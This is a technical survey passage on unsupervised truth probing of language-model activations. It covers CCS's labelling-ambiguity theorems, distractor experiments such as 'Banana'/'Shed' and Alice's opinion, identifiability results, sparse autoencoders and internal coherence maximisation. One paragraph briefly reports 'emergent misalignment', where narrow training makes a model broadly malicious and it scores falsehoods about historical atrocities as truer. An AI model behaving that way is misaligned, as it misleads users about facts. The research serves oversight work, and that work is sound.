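Take four questions, and let h be 1 when the question mentions an animal.

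| Question | Right answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe is wrong about the last two questions, but its loss is 0, the same as a perfect truth probe's. The contrast pairs do not rule it out, because they require only that a statement and its negation get opposite values, and either one can get the higher value. Each question therefore adds a binary choice, so four questions allow 16 optimal labellings and a thousand allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The sign ambiguity described earlier was a single binary choice for the whole probe, whereas this ambiguity grows with the dataset.

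### Any probe can switch to another labelling at no cost

Theorem 2 shows that truth has no advantage in the symmetrised loss, even among the imperfect probes that training produces. These probes are imperfect because they pass their output through a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

Start with any probe p and any target labelling g. Wherever the probe's answer already agrees with g, keep its two outputs. Wherever it disagrees, replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻. The consistency loss, which can also be written [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]², becomes

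[(1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]²

and this is the same number. The confidence loss is also unchanged, because swapping p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ only reorders the four values whose minimum it takes. But the average that determines the answer, [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]/2, turns into 1 minus itself, so the answer flips (unless the average was exactly 0.5). The new probe has the old loss on every single question and gives the answers in g.

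In the table below, the first probe answers all four questions correctly. Flipping its answers to the last two questions gives the second probe, which is the animal detector.

| Question | First probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Answer | Second probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Answer | Loss of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (0.95, 0.10) | Yes | (0.95, 0.10) | Yes | 0.005 |
| Is Paris in Italy? | (0.20, 0.90) | No | (0.20, 0.90) | No | 0.020 |
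| Is 7 a prime number? | (0.80, 0.10) | Yes | (0.20, 0.90) | No | 0.020 |
| Are spiders insects? | (0.10, 0.70) | No | (0.90, 0.30) | Yes | 0.050 |

Both probes have an average loss of about 0.024. The original CCS loss lacks this exact symmetry. A pair at (0.9, 0.2) has a confidence loss of 0.04, while its flipped version at (0.1, 0.8) has a confidence loss of 0.01. But that difference arises because the formula favors outputs near 0 without justification, and it has nothing to do with truth.

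### How the two impossibility results compare

Each result relies on an operation that changes what the method is supposed to find but leaves everything the method uses unchanged. Locatello and colleagues use the entangling map T, which mixes all the factors and preserves their distribution, and Farquhar and colleagues use the flip. The two results otherwise have rather different strengths.

| | Locatello and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
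|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The distribution of the observations | The CCS loss on every contrast pair |
| What changes | The factors behind the observations | The answers to the questions |
| Methods covered | All that use only the observations | Those that minimise the CCS loss |
| Generative model | Needed | Not needed |
| Independent factors | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Rival solutions | Always available, since mixing functions are unrestricted | Perhaps out of reach of a linear probe |

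The CCS result needs fewer assumptions than the 2019 theorem of Locatello and colleagues because it is mostly a fact about the CCS loss formula. It assumes nothing about how activations arise, and it holds for yes/no labels, which the theorem does not cover. But it also rules out less, because two probes with the same CCS loss may still differ in ways that show up in the unlabelled activations, such as how widely they separate the data or how simple they are. Another unsupervised method could use those differences. The entangled factors in the 2019 theorem cannot be distinguished from the original factors this way, because both imply exactly the same distribution of observations.

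The last row of the table matters most for practice. To flip the answer to "Is 7 a prime number?" but not to "Are cats mammals?", a probe needs something in the activations that distinguishes the questions it should flip from the others. A linear probe has only one weight per coordinate and a constant, so it may be unable to do this, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorems prove that the rival probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Which probe training finds depends on inductive biases, which may vary with the prompt, the optimiser and the language model. The theorems therefore undercut the argument that CCS finds truth *because of its loss*, but experiments are needed to determine what it finds.

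### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used three of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used: IMDb (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (classifying texts by topic). They tested three language models: T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they applied two generic methods to the differences between the activations of each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, on an ordinary prompt and on an altered one.

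In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With the ordinary prompt, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied by seed, and a substantial number of its 50 runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

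A simple detector for "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because the word is the same in both halves of a pair and the detector would give both the same value. The low-loss probe is the one from Theorem 1, which gives a high value to "positive" followed by Banana and to "negative" followed by Shed. Normalisation doesn't remove this pattern, because half of the "positive" texts end in each word, so the pattern averages out. The result implies that Chinchilla's activations contained this combination of label and word in a form that a linear probe could detect.

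The second experiment used a more natural distraction than the random word "banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and each review came with a sentence giving her view, "positive" or "negative" at random. The prompt then asked for the reader's own opinion. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the reviews, and this time CCS did so consistently across seeds. The result was similar at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues examined. In T5-FLAN-XXL, one mention of Alice's view was not enough to produce the effect, so they had to repeat it about five times.

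Farquhar and colleagues are careful not to claim that these probes represent what Alice believes. The probes may only have detected whether the final word matched the earlier one, since "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "positive" repeats a word and "positive" followed by "negative" does not. The experiment is good evidence that an unsupervised method can find a feature other than truth, but weak evidence that this feature is a simulated belief.

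The third experiment left out the stated opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a DBpedia text from two options, after three worked examples answered by Alice. In the altered prompt, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the right one was "company". Half the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, though they still did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly kept to the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate under both prompts.

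This experiment comes closest to a simulated belief, but the text to be judged ended with a report of what Alice says, such as "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice always avoids "company", the report that she picked the other option is true. A probe that agrees with her may therefore be tracking the truth of the sentence as written.

### The wording of the prompt

In the last of these experiments, Farquhar and colleagues inserted no feature and compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably have chosen for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked only whether an answer was true. Another added an instruction to read the question literally and avoid popular myths. The third gave the same instruction to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy, and both longer prompts did better, especially with PCA and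 k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. That seems a little too strong, since the instructions also change what the language model computes. A warning about myths may lead the model to represent the correct answer more clearly, and then even a perfect method would do better with the warning. Their practical point still holds, because a researcher has to choose a prompt, the choice affects the result, and only labels showed that the plain prompt was worse. The evidence on prompts is mixed, however. Burns and colleagues found CCS less sensitive to wording than the models' own answers, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 percentage points against 6.9 (before adjusting the threshold).

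In all these experiments, logistic regression with labels did well, so the information about the right answer was still in the activations. The unsupervised methods picked a different feature, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as the most "prominent" one. This is partly because the confidence term tends to favour directions with high variance. Schouten and Bloem fitted CCS to nine datasets on Llama-2-7B with 30 seeds each. Accuracy was 99% or 100% on simple statements about cities and number comparisons when they read the activation at the answer word, but only 54% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They argue that where CCS was unreliable, the contrast pairs had failed to isolate a single feature. On this account, the good benchmark results come from datasets in which truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the halves of each pair.

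The experiments have limits too. Farquhar and colleagues report every seed, whereas Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, so the original procedure might have discarded some of the bad runs. Most of the altered prompts were also designed to distract.

### More realistic distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether the problem persists with more natural data and a wider range of methods. They tried CCS and PCA probes, prompting methods in which the language model labels examples and then learns from its own labels, and probes trained on an easy labelled task in the hope that they would carry over to a hard one. The experiments on distracting features used Llama 3.1 8B.

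Their first test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, the methods had to choose the better of two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, the prompt also included a statement that a professor had arrived at the answer of one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy when exclamation marks and other punctuation were added to a random solution, and within 2 points when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar, but they have no measure of salience that is separate from the effect itself.

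The second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers mostly matched the labels for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method's answers still matched political leaning better than correctness, except those of the ensembles of PCA probes. Similarly, on online comments, the methods tended to label toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. This is probably the most worrying result of the group for anyone who wants to use such a probe, because the prompt was clear and the competing feature was already in the data rather than inserted.

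CCS also depends on the right answer being "Yes" about as often as "No", which a researcher without labels cannot check. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data. CCS and PCA did clearly worse when all the solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well as with balanced data or better when all were incorrect. The second result is surprising because normalisation should in that case erase the difference in truth along with the difference in the final word. One possible reason is that subtracting the average leaves any variation in how obviously wrong a solution is, but Canavan and colleagues do not test this.

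A more realistic version used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen malicious sequence as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is chance). When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy, labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Scores were low even with balanced data, which the blog summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) attributes to features such as answer length.

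Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with normative political claims, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured the share of the variance in scores that came from variation within the maths problems. This share would be near 100% if every political claim got the same middling score, and 50% if scores varied equally on both sets. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%. CCS had largely learned to separate maths from politics, and one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

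The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and it may have made it too easy to sort examples by source. They also tried combining many probes and adding the loss on an easy labelled task to the CCS loss. Each remedy helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. In real use, people turn to unsupervised methods because they have no labels, so they would have no sign that a probe had settled on political leaning instead of truth.

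### Simulated speakers

A defender of unsupervised probing could accept all this and look for a better objective. Negation is only one of the rules that truth obeys, so a method that also required consistency across "and", "or" and "if" might exclude bananas and political leaning. Farquhar and colleagues think such a method would exclude the crudest distractions but still fail, because a powerful language model can simulate what other people believe, and a feature representing someone's beliefs can satisfy the same rules.

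If the only rule is that a claim and its negation get opposite labels, there are eight ways to label two unrelated claims, A and B, and the claim "A and B". The rule for "and" leaves four, one for each combination of labels for A and B. Exactly one of these four is the truth. The other three are what someone would believe who was wrong about A, B or both but reasoned correctly from there. Logical rules can therefore exclude incoherent speakers, but they can't separate a well-informed speaker from a coherent but mistaken one. A nineteenth-century physicist who believed in the aether could pass every such test. The language model's own beliefs might fail one, since nothing guarantees that they are consistent.

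Some evidence suggests that language models contain features of this kind. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) tested Mistral-7B on short stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. In one story, a barista fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Linear probes trained with labels on many parts of the network could detect whether a claim about the jug was true in the story. Probes on most of those parts could not detect whether the barista believed the claim, but probes on a group of parts in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. Pushing the activations towards "the character believes this and it is false" raised the share of story pairs that the model answered correctly from 31% to 58%, so the model seems to use this information.

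Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found something similar for the role that the model plays. They fitted a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B using ordinary yes/no questions with known answers. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an AI starts claiming to be conscious. For questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the direction reversed, so answers it had first marked as factual now came out as non-factual. For general science questions, it stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as one, had a much weaker effect.

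Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side, since training a model to play historical figures barely raised the truth scores of the false beliefs those figures held. However, under every method of inducing the role, the scores of false claims that the figure would have believed held up better than those of similar false claims that the figure would have rejected. A different intervention, "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28 on the same scale. All three studies used labels to fit their probes, so they show that a speaker's view can be present in the activations or can change a probe's truth reading, but not that an unsupervised method would single it out.

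### Are there few enough candidates to check?

In reply to the argument from simulated speakers, Burns accepts that a language model may represent several truth-like features, such as what a typical human would say and what the model itself takes to be true. But he expects there to be few, because computing what one particular celebrity would think of each sentence is of little use to a model unless the prompt mentions that person. If only a handful of features are consistently present, a researcher could find them one at a time by requiring each new probe to be uncorrelated with the previous ones. Picking the right one would then take only a little extra information, since one yes/no distinction is enough for two candidates and ten are enough for 1,024. Questions that no human can answer might provide one such distinction, because a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near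 50% on them, while a feature for the beliefs of a more knowledgeable model should give probabilities near 0 or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many features could be mistaken for truth. They note that language models can represent a great many features, and that other people's beliefs are useful for predicting internet text, which was written by different political groups and cultures, by superstitious people and by famous ones. The proposed test can separate the model's beliefs from those of a human, but not from those of a simulated expert who knows more than any human, because that expert would also be confident on the hard questions.

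The dispute depends on how many of these features are active on an ordinary, neutral prompt, which is fewer than the model could represent if asked. The stories about the barista slightly support Burns, since the facts of the story could be read in far more places than the character's belief, even though the story was about that character. But the models in that study had only 7 billion parameters, and each story followed a single character. Neither Burns nor Farquhar and colleagues give a count, and a list meant to contain the truth is useful only if there is some way to know that it is complete.

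## The view that trained networks and simple probes supply the missing assumptions

The impossibility theorems cover many cases that don't arise in practice. The mixing function in the 2019 theorem can be anything, and the rival probes in the argument against CCS can be arbitrarily complicated. But a language model comes from one kind of architecture trained on one kind of data, and a linear probe can express very little. On this view, the theorems describe a worst case, and training and the simplicity of the probe supply the missing assumptions. This is compatible with the 2019 result, since Locatello and colleagues called recovery impossible only "without inductive biases on both the models and the data".

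### The early evidence from CCS

Burns and colleagues supposed that few other features in a language model are consistent under negation, as truth is. Their claim must be about the features that trained models actually represent, since even a coin-flip rule can satisfy the CCS loss.

Some of their evidence came from fitting CCS on one dataset and testing it on the others, some of which used different answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative". Probes fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points more than probes fitted on each dataset separately. A probe that detected only positive sentiment should have done badly on questions about common sense or story endings. The direction was also easy to find. PCA on the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair reached 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, and CCS sometimes did well after fitting on a single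 pair, though results varied a lot between datasets.

When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, CCS kept its accuracy on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question. On activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that earlier layers hold information that the output does not reflect. They also noted that starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than from imitation of the errors.

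These were small models by today's standards, and the later experiments with opinions and political leaning refute the general claim of near-uniqueness. They do not refute the weaker claim that training makes some features much easier to find than others. Several later theoretical results bear on why that might be and how much it could help a researcher recover.

### Restricting the mixing function

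Linear ICA works because it excludes the curved mixing functions that the counterexamples need. One can relax linearity somewhat without allowing those functions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* gives results for several larger classes, starting with conformal maps. A conformal map preserves angles locally, so near any point it amounts to a rotation (or reflection) and a change of scale, both of which can vary from place to place. For example, the Mercator projection keeps the shapes of small islands but distorts their relative sizes.

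The entangling map T from the 2019 theorem is not conformal. In the worked example with two uniform factors, near the point (0.9, 0.5), T stretches a small step in the first factor to about 1.5 times its length and shrinks a small step in the second to about 0.66 times its length. A tiny square there becomes a rectangle, whose diagonals no longer cross at right angles. If the true mixing function is conformal, the rival built with T is not, so anyone justified in assuming conformal mixing can discard the rival. With three or more factors, a formula with a limited number of parameters describes all conformal maps between spaces of equal dimension, and the proof relies on this.

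Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restrict which factors affect which observations but place almost no restriction on the shape of the function. With three speakers and three microphones, for example, the first microphone might pick up speakers 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 1 and 3. Each speaker is then the only one shared by some pair of microphones. Zheng and colleagues call this condition structural sparsity. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the sparsest mixing function that fits the data recovers the factors, because rival solutions mix factors and so tend to create connections that the true function lacks. The same idea can make Gaussian factors recoverable under linear mixing. If each of two microphones picks up only its own speaker, a 45-degree rotation of the factors increases the number of connections from two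 to four.

| Mixing functions allowed | Are the factors identifiable? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, with at most one Gaussian factor | Order, shift, and each factor's scale and sign |
| Conformal | Yes, with at most one Gaussian factor and mild conditions on the densities | Order, shift, signs, and one scale for all factors |
| Structurally sparse | Yes, for the sparsest fit | Order, and an invertible transformation of each factor |
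| Orthogonal (each factor moves the data at right angles to the others) | Locally: no wrong solutions shade continuously into the true one | Whether separate wrong solutions exist |
| Volume-preserving | No | Infinitely many mixtures |

The assumptions in these rows are all hard to justify for truth probing. A statement's topic, tone and truth are first expressed in a sentence, which many layers of a network then turn into an activation. There is no obvious reason for this process to preserve angles or have the right pattern of gaps. Linear mixing has more support because linear probes work so often, but the whole mixing function could still be nonlinear even if a few concepts lie along directions.

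### What next-token prediction fixes

Another line of work avoids hidden factors altogether. It asks how much two models can differ inside if they make the same predictions. A language model computes its final-layer activation f(x) for a text x and compares it with a list of numbers g(y) that it stores for each token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

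where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that this form fixes f up to an invertible linear map. Their proof is short. Take two tokens a and b and divide their probabilities. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

If a second model with functions f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities, then for every text

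(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Now take as many pairs of tokens as the activation has numbers, and write the differences in g as the columns of a matrix L, and those in g′ as the columns of L′. The equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ · f(x)

and the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every text. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of invertible matrices the diversity condition. It takes at least one more token than the activation has numbers, which is easy to satisfy: the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

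The 2019 impossibility theorem does not apply here, because each text comes with an observed next token, which works like a label with tens of thousands of possible values. If two models f and f′ make the same predictions, then for any linear probe θ on f there is a linear probe θ′ on f′ that gives the same output on every text. So if a linear probe can separate true from false in one model, some linear probe can do so in every model that makes the same predictions.

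Trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues tested how similar their activations are. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2, reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, and looked for the linear maps that made each pair of models' activations most correlated. The final layers agreed more closely than three earlier layers did, as the theorem would suggest. In image models, agreement rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

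Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and the assumption that both models have activations of the same length. They found that two models give the same next-token probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their activations that affect the predictions. The remaining parts can differ in any way. They also proved that, under a further condition, certain linear properties hold either in every model with the same predictions or in none.

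One of these properties is a form of linear probing. A model has it if a linear probe on the activation for a text alone reproduces the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give if the text were followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?" If the question is "Is this statement true?", the probe reproduces the model's own answer, even when the model says "yes" to a popular misconception. The theorem therefore explains why a probe for what a model would say might exist in every equivalent model, but it leaves open whether there is also a probe for what the model holds to be true.

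Marconato and colleagues point out that the assumption of identical predictions may fail, because activations of a fixed length limit what a model can express and because the formula gives every token some probability, whereas some sequences never occur in real text. Their theorem allows large distortions in the parts of an activation that do not affect predictions. Such distortions would ruin the parallel patterns that appear when researchers plot the main directions of variation, yet researchers still see these patterns. To explain this, they suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour a small subset of the models that the theorem allows, which is the sort of inductive bias the optimistic case needs.

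### Activations as log-probabilities of concepts

None of this connects activations to hidden factors. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make that connection by assuming that a set of discrete concepts c, such as language or topic, generates both the text so far and the next token. The concepts can depend on each other in any way, and different combinations can produce the same text. If a model has learned the true next-token probabilities, then approximately

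f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c₁ | x), …, log p(c_ℓ | x)] + b

where c₁ to c_ℓ are all the possible combinations of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Besides the diversity condition, the approximation requires that the text and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that swapping one token for another in a chosen set barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

With 20 yes/no concepts there are 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and the matrix A compresses their log-probabilities into a few thousand numbers. No such matrix is invertible, so one cannot in general recover the full list of log-probabilities from an activation. However, Liu and colleagues show that when two texts differ in only one yes/no concept, the difference between their activations lies along a fixed direction, and a linear classifier can separate the texts.

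This is probably the most direct theoretical support for linear truth probes, if truth is among the concepts. But the result for single concepts also assumes that the text alone almost settles the value of every concept, which is rarely true for disputed claims, where a truth probe would be most useful. It is also unclear what the probability of "true" given a text would mean in a model of how people write. If people state a misconception as confidently as they state a fact, it will be impossible to tell the two apart from the text or from log-probabilities estimated from it.

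To test the theory, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts, each represented by pairs of words or phrases that differ only in that concept. They computed a direction for each concept from the differences between activations and trained a classifier for each on the same pairs. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier aligned with its own concept's direction much more than with the others. Some of that agreement was inevitable because the directions and classifiers came from the same pairs. Making the pairs also required people who already knew the concepts.

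### Inner layers

Truth probes often read middle layers, which the theorems about the final layer do not cover. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to middle layers and separates two properties that earlier work tended not to distinguish. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model yields the same representation up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches a hidden factor in the process that generated the data. Roeder and colleagues proved statistical identifiability, but truth probing needs something close to structural identifiability.

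For inner layers, Nelson and colleagues assume that the network's outputs are identifiable and that the part of the network after the chosen layer distorts small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two trained models then agree at that layer up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error of at most

ε = C · √(2L + L²)

where C does not depend on the model. The error is 0 if the later layers preserve distances exactly. It grows quickly at first: a distortion of 1% gives 0.14C, 10% gives 0.46C and 100% gives 1.73C. Nelson and colleagues concede that the distortion is difficult to measure, though they note that several popular training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

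Nelson and colleagues then apply linear ICA to the activations, which leaves only the order and signs of the components unknown. Two training runs should then yield nearly the same list of components, with no labels and few assumptions about the data. To conclude that the components are the real factors, they must further assume that the process that generated the data also roughly preserves distances. Under this assumption, they prove structural identifiability for models that compress their input and rebuild it perfectly. In practice, ICA on plain autoencoders was competitive with some of the best methods on standard disentanglement benchmarks, and in a large model of microscope images it separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches.

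What holds for models with the same predictions also may not hold for models with similar predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and others that two language models can make very close predictions, as measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have quite different final-layer activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, but a language model may represent many more features than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows for this by learning a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as there are dimensions. It writes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions, and the list of weights is called the code. Researchers often interpret the directions as concepts, so one might hope to find a direction for truth among them.

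Even when the dictionary is known, an activation can have more than one code. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: "credible" at (1, 0), "cheerful" at (0, 1) and "enthusiastic" at (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals two units of "credible" plus one of "cheerful", but also one unit of "credible" plus 1.41 of "enthusiastic". Both sums are exact and use two directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately with different active features.

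They also give conditions under which two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Both SAEs must reconstruct the activations with little error. The directions active in any two observed codes must, taken together, be close to perpendicular. The example violates this condition because its three directions cancel out in the combination "credible" + "cheerful" − 1.41 "enthusiastic". The weights must also vary enough, and no two features may always occur together. This last condition would fail for truth in a dataset where every true statement came from the same reliable speaker.

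To see whether real SAEs agree, Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times with different random seeds and matched the features of each pair. The table gives the average similarity of matched directions (1 means identical) and the fraction of features active in either SAE that are active in both. The artificial data came from a known dictionary of random directions, and the real activations came from a small language model, Pythia-160M.

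| SAE | Similarity of directions: artificial data | Shared active features: artificial data | Similarity of directions: Pythia | Shared active features: Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| … and a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| … and a more powerful encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

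Every SAE used 40 active features per token on Pythia, so two standard SAEs with an overlap of 0.40 share about 23 of the 40. Two SAEs of the best version share about 31. On artificial data the full set of changes gave almost perfect agreement, but on Pythia it did no better than the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulties are the cause. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case the theorem's conditions could not hold.

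More stable features were not clearly more meaningful. Probes that use only a few SAE features recovered known concepts with 91% accuracy for all four versions. Liu and colleagues matched each of their 27 concepts to the closest SAE feature, and in Pythia models the average correlation stayed below 0.8 for every type of SAE they tried. A truth feature found by one SAE would therefore need checking against other SAEs and against labels.

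### Internal coherence maximisation

The most impressive results for unsupervised methods come from one that does not read activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model finds mutually predictable. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their labels and estimates the probability of this one's label. The score of the whole set is

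score = α · (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of logical contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. A contradiction might be two different answers to one question that both carry the label "True". The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can escape from a bad start. Wen and colleagues then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or as training data.

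| Task | ICM | Training on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K (correctness of maths solutions) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca (which reply is more helpful and harmless) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from single human annotators, and ICM outperformed them. ICM also predicted the gender of blog authors with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human judges. In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used ICM labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored about the same as one trained with production-grade human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

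ICM avoids the flaw that Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS, since reversing the answers to a few questions makes the other labels harder to predict. Wen and colleagues found that removing the logical rule made little difference on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, however, the search without the rule nearly always gave every example the same label. So the rule mainly excludes useless solutions, and the pretrained model's predictions select among the rest. Burns and colleagues explained the success of CCS rather differently.

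Mutual predictability alone doesn't single out truth either, since labels for "mentions an animal" are also easy to predict from each other. The wording of the task probably steers the method toward truth. Each example in the truth task ends with "I think this Claim is" followed by "True" or "False", and a model trained on human text has learned how people use those words. In an artificial task from Wen and colleagues, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it found what the pretrained model already treated as a good poem and had no way to learn of a preference for poems about the sun. Canavan and colleagues found that on political statements, such methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

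Memorization may also explain part of the scores. TruthfulQA and GSM8K are public, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether either dataset was in the Llama models' pretraining data. They note that the data used for the Claude assistant were certainly not in its pretraining data.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as its joint log-probability under a language model, where each answer conditions on the ones before it. ICM maximises a close variant. A coherent set of answers is one that the model can describe briefly, so choosing it is a form of the old statistical practice of preferring simple hypotheses. Qiu and colleagues consider learning from N labelled questions and many unlabelled ones. They choose the set of answers π that maximises its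 accuracy on the labelled questions minus the penalty

√[(−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where P(π) is the prior probability of the answers and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. They prove that, among penalties of this kind, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers, and they argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available.

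The guarantee depends heavily on the number of labels, N. Suppose P(π) is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 labels the penalty is 0.15. With ten it is 1.5, more than any possible accuracy, so the formula guarantees nothing, and with no labels it is undefined. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when coherence alone gives the same result without labels. In their theory the missing supervision comes from pretraining, so the prior is only as good as the match between human text and the truth. The TruthfulQA score suggests that this match can be good even for popular misconceptions, though the doubt about memory still applies.

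### Which direction is truth?

Suppose, then, that the theorems about trained models hold exactly, and that the only thing unknown about an activation is an invertible linear map. Let t be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let s be 1 or −1 depending on whether the speaker in the text would agree with it. Assume for simplicity that t and s are independent and balanced. Here are two models with the same predictions:

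model B: activation = (t + s, s)

model C: activation = (t, t + s)

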